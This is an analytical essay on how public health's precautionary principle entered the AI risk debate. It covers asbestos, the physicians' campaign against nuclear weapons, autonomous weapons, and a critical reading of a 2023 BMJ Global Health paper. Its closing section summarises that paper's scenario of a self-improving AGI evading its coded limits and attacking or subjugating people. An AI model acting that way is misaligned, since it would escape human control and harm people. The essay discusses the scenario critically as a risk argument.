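# Public health's precautionary framing of AI risk: how it entered the debate and what it changed

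## What precaution means in public health

Public health is the part of medicine and government that protects the health of whole populations, mostly by preventing disease and injury. Its older subjects include dirty water, infections, tobacco and dangerous work. Since 2023, some doctors, public health researchers, medical journals and global health bodies have added artificial intelligence (AI) to these subjects. In their medical framing, AI risk is a matter of human health on which health professionals should speak and act. Several also want governments to step in before anyone can prove how large the danger is. They rely on the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the science is settled. The rule grew out of environmental policy, and people use the term for demands that vary widely in strength.

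### Populations and prevention

Public health officers look for the causes of illness in whole populations, such as a town or a trade, and those causes often lie far outside medicine. In the foreword to Martuzzi and Tickner's *The precautionary principle* (2004), a book from the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), Roberto Bertollini listed exclusion and deprivation as threats to health alongside toxic chemicals and radiation. He added that decisions in fields "apparently distant from health" often affect it. Researchers call the conditions that shape health outside medical care, such as work, income, security and political rights, the social determinants of health. On this view, a technology that takes away people's jobs or political rights can be a health hazard even if it never physically injures anyone.

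Practitioners sort prevention into three levels, and the 2024 review *Climate Change Adaptation Methods for Public Health Prevention in Australia* gives the usual definitions. Primary prevention reduces exposure to a hazard before disease begins. Secondary prevention detects the first signs of disease and acts on them early. Tertiary prevention limits the damage after diagnosis. In a dusty factory, these would be a fan to draw dust away from the machines, regular lung examinations, and care for workers who are already ill. Some writers add an earlier level, "primordial" prevention, which changes the broad social conditions that make disease more likely.

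Public health workers prefer to act early when they can. *Are We on the Same Page?*, a 2011 article on American chemicals policy, describes primary prevention as the first principle of public health and a variant of precaution. *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Science* (Kriebel, Tickner and colleagues, 2001) likewise treats prevention and precaution as nearly the same, and counts the physician's duty to "first do no harm" as a related idea. The two still differ, because older public health campaigns, as Martuzzi and Tickner concede, targeted hazards that had already been identified and "proven", while precaution applies before that has been done.

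### The principle and its versions

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. Kriebel and colleagues remark that "foresight principle" would have been an equally good and more positive translation. Governments wrote the principle into treaties on North Sea pollution, ozone-depleting chemicals and fisheries. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which they adopted in June 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

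Governments limited Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures, and states need only act "according to their capabilities". The principle concerns the environment and doesn't mention human health. The only excuse it rules out is a lack of full scientific certainty, so a government that does nothing because action is too expensive hasn't broken it.

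Human health became an explicit part of the precautionary principle in January 1998, when 32 people met for three days at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, an American charity. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) lists scholars, treaty negotiators, a farmer, a steelworkers' union official, a Greenpeace campaigner and one delegate from Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American doctors' group. The participants wrote that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They dropped the condition that the harm be serious, did not mention cost, and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. They complained that existing methods, including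 risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them.

Joel Tickner and Ted Schettler, who were both at Wingspread, were among Kriebel's co-authors on the 2001 paper. It condensed the Wingspread statement into four components: taking preventive action under uncertainty, shifting the burden of proof to the proponent, exploring a wide range of alternatives, and increasing public participation in decisions. Health researchers still use the list, including in *The Precautionary Principle for Shift-Work Research and Decision-Making* in 2018 and *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* in 2025.

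One of the paper's examples is the US ban on passengers using mobile phones in flight, which was based on some anecdotal evidence that the phones disturbed navigation. In 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration commissioned a study, which found no interference. The agency kept the ban anyway because it had no strong evidence of safety either. It was acting under uncertainty and putting the burden of proof on showing safety, and few people minded. Precaution is much harder to agree on once people depend on something. Kriebel and colleagues imagine that passengers had been using phones all along and that a few aircraft had malfunctioned. The losses from a ban would then have been measurable, and officials would probably have asked for a cost-benefit analysis, even though nobody could estimate the risk with any confidence.

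The paper illustrates the role of alternatives with soft plastic toys that children chew. Evidence that the softening chemical harmed people was weak, but the Danish environment agency acted against it, reasoning that small children were swallowing it, that it was toxic to animals, that substitutes existed and that the toys didn't need it. The Los Angeles school district took a milder approach to pesticides, telling its staff to consider nonchemical methods first and then to choose the least harmful product, without banning any.

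Participation has a scientific purpose as well as a democratic one. When neighbours of a power plant ask whether it is making them ill, a scientist may accurately report whether its emissions meet the current standard without answering their question.

A statistical argument supports precaution. A researcher testing whether a chemical causes disease can err by reporting an effect that doesn't exist or by missing one that does. By convention, researchers limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% but often accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect. This guards against spurious discoveries, but when the possible discovery is a hazard, it also makes a negative result less reassuring than it sounds.

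The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes weak versions of the precautionary principle from strong ones. In the weak version, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, so a regulator may act without decisive evidence of harm. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls this sensible and gives Rio as his example. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a post on a trade law blog, quotes his description of the strong version, in which regulators should prevent a risky activity "unless and until" science shows that the damage will not occur. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects that version as "paralyzing", while Sachs (2011) defends it as a practical guide for reforming American chemicals law.

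The Wingspread statement is closer to the strong version, though its signers never specified how much proof a proponent must provide or whether the activity must stop in the meantime. The phone ban applied the strong version. A moratorium does too, because it halts an activity until stated conditions, such as regulation, are met. A group of health researchers called for a moratorium on one kind of AI in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. The weak version is enough to justify a rule that companies must report accidents. A moratorium and a reporting rule need different arguments, even when the same people call for both as precautions.

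Even the weak version of the principle requires some evidence before it applies. According to *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station*, an expert group convened by UNESCO held that the grounds for concern must be "plausible or tenable" and that the aim is to reduce risk, not eliminate it. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, describe levels of proof ranging from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt". The right level depends on the size of the harm, the benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction, and the agency regards the choice as political.

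### Asbestos, 1898 to 2001

Bertollini named asbestos and tobacco among the mistakes people made by waiting far too long for definitive evidence. Gee and Greenberg tell the history of asbestos mainly from British records in *Asbestos*, their chapter of *Late lessons*.

Mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under the microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with damaged lungs. The man told him that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but said the disease was now less likely to occur because factories took considerable trouble over dust. The inquiry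 left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked the patient's story. In the same year a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and officials largely ignored him too.

By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, while British factory officials had investigated twice and found too little evidence to take further action. The first health survey of asbestos workers, published in 1930, examined 363 people and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by the dust. The rate was 66% among those with 20 years or more in the job and zero among those with under four years. The survey probably understated the problem because it missed everyone who had already left through ill health. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process,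 and the authorities prosecuted two offenders under them in 37 years.

The cancers caused by asbestos took longer to detect. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with 20 years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. Directors of the company that had requested the study tried to suppress it. In 1960 doctors in South Africa published 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and found that all but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos. Some had only played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the tumour appeared about 40 years later. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

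Doctors did not always favour caution. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, called a complete ban on asbestos "ludicrous", arguing that the material often had no substitute and saved more lives than it could endanger. Its editors underestimated the deaths. Their claim about substitutes was also largely outside medicine, and they made it even though American refineries had been using mineral wool since the 1940s. Television eventually did more than the journals to persuade the British government to act. A 1982 documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying at 47 after a few months' work in an asbestos plant, and ministers responded with licensing and tighter exposure limits.

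France banned asbestos in 1997, Britain decided to do so in 1998, and the European Union followed in 1999. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* opens with the hundred years between Deane's report and Britain's decision. Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost on appeal in 2001. The appeal body held that a country does not have to quantify a health risk before acting on it, and may rely on respected scientists who hold a minority view.

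Gee and Greenberg call one trap in this history the "latency lacuna". When a disease takes decades to appear, the sick are always people who breathed the dirtier air of the past. A factory owner can truthfully reply that conditions have improved, and no one can show that the new level is unsafe until another 20 to 40 years pass. Murray made the first such reply in 1906. Workers could be misled as well, because they saw only the colleagues who had survived. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s, they pointed to the healthy old colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party.

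Around 2000, researchers expected asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. A Dutch study from the same period calculated that a national ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion guilders.

These numbers are terrible, but not all of them support precaution. The European Environment Agency distinguishes risk, where people know both the harm and its probability, from uncertainty, where they know only the harm, and ignorance, where they know neither. It classes asbestos as a risk from 1965 onward, so the Dutch figure measures the consequences of failing to act on what everyone in the field already knew, which is a failure of ordinary prevention. The better evidence for precaution is that enforcing strict dust control against asbestosis before 1930 would also have prevented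 many cancers that no one had yet discovered. However, the agency chose asbestos as a case knowing that the warnings had been right, and it acknowledges that too much precaution also has drawbacks.

### Existential risk and framing

Some of the people who warn about AI have in mind something much larger than asbestos. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Even a world war with conventional weapons would not meet his definition, because humanity could eventually recover, and 400,000 deaths from asbestos fall far short of it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research group at Oxford, granted that the phrase is jargon and that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better choice, although extinction is only one of the outcomes that Bostrom's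 definition covers.

Framing affects whether people hear about AI as a danger to patients, to workers or to the species. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the definition that communication researchers commonly use. To frame is to pick out some aspects of a situation and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a certain reading of it. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was American news during the Cold War, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the judgement, and support for the other side was the remedy. What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes, because audiences rarely supply the missing alternatives.

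Two of the studies that Entman cites concern health. In one, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The cautious programme was chosen by 72% when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22% when it was described as letting 400 die. In the other, Paul Sniderman and colleagues found that a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A health frame can therefore shift survey answers towards compulsion. Entman warned, however, that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

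Health professionals could influence the AI debate in three ways. Lawmakers and regulators could adopt their wording or reasoning, which would show in testimony, citations and the text of bills. Medical groups and AI safety groups that had not worked together before could back the same demand. Finally, health professionals could add proposals of their own. If AI researchers had published a measure before any doctor asked for it, the doctors may have lent it support, but they did not add it to the debate.

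## How doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons came to AI

Decades before any doctor warned about AI, a few doctors treated the hydrogen bomb as a problem for preventive medicine. They argued that medicine could not treat the victims of a nuclear war, so doctors had a duty to help prevent one. Two of the people who wrote about AI in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 held senior posts in the federation that grew out of that campaign. Another doctor has since proposed the federation as a model for a campaign on AI.

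### The medical case against nuclear war

In the early 1960s, some Boston doctors began meeting at the home of the cardiologist Bernard Lown. They decided to research the effects of a nuclear attack and publish their findings in a reputable journal (Miller, 2018, *Chain Reactions*). They called themselves Physicians for Social Responsibility, which later sent a delegate to Wingspread. Their papers appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 31 May 1962.

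The doctors began with a casualty estimate. A congressional subcommittee had listed the weapons the Soviet Union would probably aim at Boston, and the doctors simplified its scenario to a 20-megaton bomb on the city and an 8-megaton bomb on an air base about 20 miles away. Using published data from the atomic attacks on Japan and the wartime firestorms in Hamburg, they calculated that the larger bomb would demolish even deep shelters within four miles. Of the 3.3 to 3.7 million people then living in Greater Boston, about two million would die immediately and another million would need medical care.

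Most of the area's hospitals and doctors were inside the four-mile circle. Lown, Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger asked what the surviving doctors could do for a million severely injured people, and found no good answer. They expected patients to ask for euthanasia on a scale no doctor had faced, and thought the profession's codes of ethics would be "curiously and sadly obsolete". Shelters farther out wouldn't help much, because people within 15 miles would probably be crushed or suffocate as the fires used up the oxygen. They concluded that doctors had to take up "a new area of preventive medicine", the prevention of thermonuclear war.

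The casualty figures ruled out treatment, or tertiary prevention, and left only preventing the war. They did not establish that governments should abolish nuclear weapons, as the doctors later demanded, because a supporter of nuclear deterrence can accept every figure and reply that the threat of retaliation prevents the war. The case for abolition also needed the premise that weapons which exist may sooner or later go off. *We need to end nuclear weapons, before they end us* (Zielinski, Haines and Ruff, 2025) supplies this premise, stating that the risk of intentional or accidental nuclear war rises "with the production of every bomb". The claim is stronger for accidental war, since a threat of retaliation cannot deter a false alarm. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Forrow, Blair and colleagues, including Sidel, 1998) gave a new estimate of the medical effects for the years after the Cold War.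 But how likely an accident is, and whether deterrence works, are not medical questions.

Helen Caldicott, a leader of Physicians for Social Responsibility, recalled that after the group's symposia reporters would ask why doctors were talking about a political issue (interview quoted in Drollette, 2018).

Many doctors were willing to publish medical findings about nuclear war but reluctant to take positions on weapons policy. *Transnational Professional Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War in Britain* (Laucht, 2017) describes this reluctance at the British Medical Association. Margaret Thatcher's government maintained that effective medical care was possible during and after a nuclear war, but in 1983 the association's science board reported that the health services could not cope. Delegates approved the findings after a long debate, then voted to take no position on government policy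 about making and testing the weapons, although they supported a freeze by all sides. That year the Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons, a smaller and more militant group, declined to endorse one-sided British disarmament because doing so might alienate members.

West German doctors went further and drew up a pledge that defended a doctor's right to refuse training in war medicine. Some critics wanted the signatories to lose their licences. According to the historian Claudia Kemper, the organisers of a protest in October 1983 chose the white coat as a sign of doctors' helplessness after a nuclear war. Laucht sees a dilemma behind all these disputes. The groups had influence because people trusted them as objective experts, but they could lose that trust by being openly political or by being so neutral that they said nothing.

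### From IPPNW to the 2017 treaty

The campaign became international in 1980, when Lown and three American colleagues met Soviet doctors in Geneva, including the cardiologist Evgeny Chazov, and agreed to found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of national doctors' groups. According to IPPNW's timeline, 80 physicians from 12 countries attended its first congress, and 100 million people later watched an unedited discussion between its American and Soviet members on Soviet television. Within five years, Miller reports, it had 145,000 members in 40 countries. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The Nobel Committee praised it for educating the public, by "spreading authoritative information" and making people aware of the consequences of atomic war, rather than for any change in the arsenals.

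IPPNW launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007, at a diplomatic meeting in Vienna. ICAN eventually called for negotiations on a ban even without the nuclear-armed states, so that those states could not block it. In 2016 IPPNW and the world federations of doctors, nurses and public health associations made the medical argument to a UN working group in a joint paper, calling prohibition and elimination the only course "commensurate with the existential danger" of the weapons.

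In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the treaty, which came into force in January 2021. IPPNW Germany (2026) counts 99 signatories. The treaty binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state supports it, so no government has dismantled a warhead under it.

### What the doctors achieved

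Doctors have often claimed credit for more than a treaty. *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* (Lee, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) says that IPPNW's physicians played a role in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which "helped usher in the end of the Cold War". It cites a 1995 article by IPPNW's founders, Lown and Chazov. Harvard Magazine's *Free Speech, the Bomb—and Donald Trump* credits IPPNW with helping to cut the world's arsenal from more than 50,000 warheads to about 13,000. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023), an August 2023 editorial co-written by the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made a similar claim about the Cold War. *Raising Our Voices against Nuclear War* (Matsubara, 2023) reports that 137 journals printed the editorial.

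The best case for direct influence is the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985. IPPNW says in its timeline that it called for a moratorium on tests weeks before the Soviet Union announced one, and that Lown and Chazov later helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to extend it. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* focuses instead on the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who had become a close adviser to Gorbachev before the halt began. The accounts are compatible, since Gorbachev could have listened to all three men, but the timing alone can't show whose advice mattered.

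Historians are more careful than the doctors. Paula Michaels, whom Miller interviewed, puts Harvard's doctors at the centre of the mid-century American disarmament movement and thinks people have forgotten them. Laucht doesn't try to measure the impact of such groups, calling it "a problematic task". How much any peace movement contributed to ending the Cold War is also disputed. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* argues that peace movements' influence was perhaps decisive. It concedes that most historical accounts give them less credit, and that the dominant view on the right and in the centre is that military pressure won.

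IPPNW drew suspicion at the time because of its Soviet half. Chazov was the Soviet deputy health minister and one of Leonid Brezhnev's doctors, as TIME's *Physicians' Plea* pointed out. Soviet members also needed government approval to attend meetings. The *Daily Express*, a British tabloid, called IPPNW "a bogus organisation, doing more for Soviet propaganda than for peace". These ties to the Soviet government probably also explain how an American cardiologist got to see Gorbachev.

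The evidence that doctors contributed to the 2017 treaty is much stronger than the evidence that they helped end the Cold War. They founded the campaign, submitted papers and took part in the negotiations.

### What a health body may ask

The WHO published reports on the health effects of nuclear war in 1983 and 1987. In 1993 its member states asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would be breaking international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The court refused to answer in July 1996 because the question lay outside the WHO's competence. The judges accepted that the organisation could study what the weapons do to people and prepare for it, but they reasoned that the injuries are the same whether or not the weapons' use is legal. On the same day they gave an opinion to the UN General Assembly, which has a much wider remit.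 IPPNW had campaigned with peace activists and lawyers for such an opinion.

The WHO's mandate to work on nuclear weapons lapsed in 2020, and IPPNW set out to restore it. Zielinski and colleagues, who were all involved, describe a year of lobbying in Geneva, with the Marshall Islands, Samoa and Vanuatu as the chief sponsors. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, a 2025 editorial published in 135 journals, still rested on the 1962 argument that no effective humanitarian response to a nuclear war is possible. It also called on leaders to make sure that artificial intelligence "can never trigger the launch" of a nuclear weapon.

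The World Health Assembly voted on 26 May 2025. Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*, reports 84 votes in favour, 14 against and 28 abstentions. IPPNW's timeline has the same figures, but Zielinski and colleagues give 86 in favour. Russia, North Korea, Britain, France and Germany were among the countries that voted no. Ukraine, Japan and Australia voted yes, but no NATO member did.

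The British delegate, speaking for about 16 European states, said that everyone already knew a nuclear war would be devastating and that no new WHO study "could materially alter that established understanding". He also complained that the study would duplicate one the General Assembly had ordered in 2024. India doubted that the WHO was the right forum. Britain in effect accepted the doctors' casualty estimates but denied that more estimates would change anything, as a believer in deterrence would. The objection about cost is weaker, since the WHO put the extra expense at $330,000 over four years.

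The sponsors stayed well within the limit the court set in 1996. In their draft to the assembly, WHO's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), they asked the Director-General to update the old reports and to report on progress in 2029. They did not ask WHO to judge the weapons' legality or to campaign for a ban.

### Autonomous weapons and the 2019 editorial

These campaigners first encountered AI as a weapon. Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how governments at the United Nations have discussed a treaty to ban these weapons since 2014. Some armies already use them. AI researchers issued their own open letter opposing them.

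In March 2019 health professionals also published an open letter, calling for an international ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that the weapons would be cheap and easy to mass-produce, that terrorists and despots would get hold of them, and that no one should leave the decision to kill a person to an algorithm. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, including AI, hosted the letter and checked the signatures. Its page for the letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019), lists 276 signatures and names Emilia Javorsky, a doctor, as the contact.

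Javorsky also wrote an editorial in the *BMJ*, a leading British medical journal, with Ira Helfand and Max Tegmark, whose groups had mostly worked apart. Helfand, a doctor from IPPNW, had helped to write the 1998 paper on accidental nuclear war. Tegmark, a physicist, represented the Future of Life Institute. The passage reprinted in the institute's *FLI March 2019 Newsletter* (2019) gives four reasons for doctors to get involved: they have campaigned successfully for weapons bans, they can describe what weapons do to people, they understand the dangers of automation, and they have experience of prevention. The editorial presented the new cause as an addition to the work against nuclear weapons. Its claim of past success is fair for the treaties, but it had no estimate of casualties in a real city like the earlier one for Boston.

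The 2019 editorial is the clearest early link between the doctors' movement and an organisation concerned with advanced AI in general, but that link is only partly visible in 2023. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), published in *BMJ Global Health* that May, named three dangers, which were autonomous weapons, the manipulation of people and the loss of work. Its five authors included Ruth Mitchell, who chaired IPPNW's board, and Carlos Umaña, IPPNW's co-president, but none of the five had written the 2019 editorial. Helfand signed the nuclear editorial that August, and in October the Future of Life Institute issued a letter on AI licensing with Encode Justice, a youth group.

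IPPNW itself has kept to the narrower subject of AI and nuclear weapons. At its congress in Nagasaki in October 2025, it set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat to oppose the use of AI in nuclear command and control.

### How far the comparison holds

Doctors had already applied the nuclear precedent to climate change. *Global Environmental Change*, an article for health care providers, called it nuclear war "in slow motion". In *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, Armitage (2025) applies the precedent to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that works at or above human level across many fields and learns on its own. He wants health professionals to form a coalition to study and publicise the health effects of AI as rigorously as International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) did those of atomic weapons.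 He grants that the risks are "not as immediately visceral as nuclear explosions".

The larger difficulty is that there is no comparable evidence for AI. Lee and colleagues put the short-term death toll of the atomic bombs at about 210,000. Survivors had more leukaemia and heart disease, and communities near test sites had more thyroid cancer. The Boston doctors could estimate the harm of a nuclear war by scaling up from injuries that other doctors had seen. Only the probability of nuclear war is unknown, which the European Environment Agency would class as uncertainty, whereas people also disagree about the harm an AI catastrophe would cause. To show that AGI may be near, Armitage cites surveys in which researchers' middle estimate for its arrival moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. These surveys show how expert opinion changed, but nobody can derive a casualty figure from them.

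Nuclear campaigners also rely on models for their worst-case estimates. IPPNW warned in the 2000s that a regional nuclear war could starve a billion people, later raised the number at risk to two billion, and in 2022 put it at a third of humanity. Lee and colleagues call extinction "more debatable" and advise doctors to talk first about the known health effects, which they consider reason enough to act. This works because preventing nuclear war would avert both the known effects and the worst case, so a doctor who doubts that it would end humanity still wants to prevent it.

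The Boston doctors had good evidence of a harm that no one could repair. AI's documented harms don't lead as directly to the remedy for its worst case. Armitage's clearest example is a commercial algorithm, applied to over 200 million people in the United States, that used past spending to measure medical need and so underestimated how many Black patients needed extra help. Its makers could correct the measure without anyone having to stop building AGI. The evidence for harms like this one is good, and they can be repaired. Losing control of an AGI might be impossible to repair, but there are no injuries from it to count.

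Abolishing nuclear weapons would also take nothing away from medicine, whereas AI is already useful to patients. Armitage lists systems that have done better than clinicians at detecting breast cancer and melanoma on images, and others that predict surgical risk or improve epidemic forecasts. Autonomous weapons are much closer to the nuclear case, because hospitals would lose nothing if governments banned them.

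Armitage separates AGI from "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for a limited range of tasks, and directs his warning at AGI. But he counts the language models of 2025 as narrow, even though by his own account they pass medical examinations, sort patients by urgency and write discharge summaries. General-purpose models have since become far more capable and more autonomous. Doctors who want to stop AGI but keep the medical benefits of AI must therefore say which general-purpose systems they would allow, a problem that the campaign against nuclear weapons never had.

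## The argument of the 2023 BMJ Global Health paper

Federspiel and colleagues published their paper on 9 May 2023, seven weeks after the Future of Life Institute's much more famous open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter's more than 30,000 signatories asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write safety protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general.

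The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, and machines that might outsmart people and escape human control. It did not discuss health, although a footnote listed human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous, as examples of work that society had paused before. "Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence" raised many of the same concerns and described how AI could make people ill or kill them.

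They may have begun the paper before the letter appeared. The journal's identifier for the paper contains the year 2022, which suggests they submitted a first version that year. But in the published abstract they "echo calls for a moratorium", so they did not present that demand as their own.

Besides the two IPPNW officers, the authors were Frederik Federspiel of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, David McCoy of a United Nations University institute in Malaysia, and Asha Asokan, an independent consultant on human rights and security. None of the five listed an affiliation in AI research. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, classed the paper as "Analysis; Opinion" in its press release, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, and noted that outside reviewers had assessed it. The authors reported no new data, so their case depends on the published evidence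 they cite and how they reason from it.

### Harms in medical care

The paper starts with harms that health researchers were already discussing. AI can make errors that injure patients and can expose their private data. It can also worsen inequality, either because developers build existing prejudice into an algorithm or because hospitals introduce the technology in ways that favour people who already have better care. In comments reprinted by Advisory Board (2023), an American health care research firm, McCoy added that clinicians might defer to machines until they lost their own skills, and that fast, widely used systems could multiply a clinical error.

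The paper's example of harm to patients is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood. According to an extract printed by Common Dreams, an American news site, an "AI-driven" oximeter gave falsely high readings for patients with darker skin, whose lack of oxygen was then undertreated. The paper attributes this to incomplete or biased data.

The harm is real, but it is a poor example of harm from AI, because ordinary oximeters make the same mistake when skin pigment absorbs some of the light. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Bickler and colleagues first reported the problem in 2005. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites studies in which oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen two or three times as often in Black patients as in White ones. BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen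 monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* reports that the largest study so far found the error in home devices too. Calibrating a device on too few dark-skinned volunteers is a data problem, but it can happen without any AI. The American algorithm that used past spending to measure medical need would have been a much better example.

The mistake does little damage to the main argument, because the paper contends that researchers have paid too much attention to the clinic. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Artificial Intelligence May Be ‘Threat’ to Human Health, Experts Warn*, the paper objects that most writers on medical AI discuss its benefits, and that those who discuss harm usually consider only its misapplication in patient care. The paper turns instead to the social determinants of health and describes three ways people could damage the health of whole populations by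 misusing narrow AI.

### Manipulation, weapons and work

Companies and governments can use AI to sort huge sets of personal records and camera images, then aim messages at individuals or watch an entire population. As examples of targeted messaging, the paper cites elections in Kenya in 2013 and 2017, the United States in 2016 and France in 2017. For surveillance, it cites China's Social Credit System, which it describes as combining facial recognition with records of people's finances, movements, police contacts and relationships. It reports that at least 75 other countries were expanding AI surveillance. It predicts that adding convincing fake images and video will lead to a general loss of trust, or to social division and conflict, "with ensuing public health impacts".

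The medical claim rests on those last five words, which name no disease and give no number of victims. War and repression kill people, so the connection is believable. But the elections are evidence of political manipulation, not clear evidence that it worked, and they don't show whether anyone fell ill. BMJ Group wrote of AI's role in "the subversion of" these elections, while Common Dreams wrote of attempts to subvert them, which is a safer claim.

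McCoy was also concerned about medical AI, which needs large amounts of personal data. He saw too few guarantees that data collected for treatment would stay out of wider surveillance. If patients began to hide things from their doctors for this reason, the link to illness would be direct, and researchers could measure it.

Like the health professionals' letter of 2019, the paper warns that lethal autonomous weapons could be mass-produced cheaply. Its authors think an attacker could easily set them up to kill "at an industrial scale". They imagine a million tiny drones packed into a single shipping container, each carrying explosives and able to recognise and reach a target. They call these weapons a new kind of weapon of mass destruction that can also be selective about whom it kills.

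This is an argument about what engineers could build. McCoy used the words "in theory" when he described a similar scenario in SBS News' *AI poses serious risks to global health and safety, doctors warn*, and he said nobody knew exactly who had the technology. Doctors have no special knowledge of how many drones fit into a container. The Boston doctors in 1962, by contrast, used their own expertise to estimate what a bomb would do to a city's hospitals.

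"Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence" has its strongest medical evidence on job loss. It cites projections that automation will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade, with low- and middle-income countries hit harder. According to the paper, unemployed people are more likely to drink heavily, use illegal drugs, be overweight, have depression and be at risk of suicide. So far, automation has also tended to move income from workers to the owners of capital. The paper acknowledges that people would gain a lot from the end of repetitive, dangerous and unpleasant jobs.

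The evidence that AI will harm health by replacing workers is weaker than it looks. The forecast of job losses ranges from tens to hundreds of millions, which is too wide to be of much use. People who are already ill or depressed are also more likely to lose their jobs, so unemployment doesn't cause all of the illness that accompanies it. And the studies of unemployment come from societies in which most adults are expected to work. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* acknowledges this last problem, saying that no one knows how people would react if work became unavailable or unnecessary. It calls for policies that would "break the association between unemployment and ill health". But if governments can do that with better incomes or public services, AI could take over a great deal of work without making people ill, and no one would need to slow it down.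 The paper goes some way towards accepting this when it asks health experts to argue for a "radical rethink" of society, a phrase quoted in *AI risks worsening health inequalities and harming patients, experts warn* (Hacker, 2023).

### Self-improving AGI

In each of these cases, people do the harm, using AI as a tool. The paper's argument about AGI is different because the machine itself may be the danger. An AGI that improves itself might learn to get around the limits in its code and develop its own purposes. It might also be connected to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons. It could then attack or subjugate people, or harm them unintentionally by disrupting the systems they depend on or using up their resources. The paper concludes that the potential for this "is real and has to be considered".

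Each step in this argument describes something that could happen, but a reader can accept them all without knowing whether the chance of disaster is one in two or one in a million. The paper cites a survey of members of an AI society as evidence of what specialists expect. According to a Daily Mail report, reposted as Wombatech's *'AI is an existential threat to humanity'*, 18% believed that developing AGI would be existentially catastrophic, and half expected AGI to arrive between 2040 and 2065. AI has since advanced much faster than those dates implied, so it is more urgent to know how likely disaster is, but the faster progress doesn't establish that probability.

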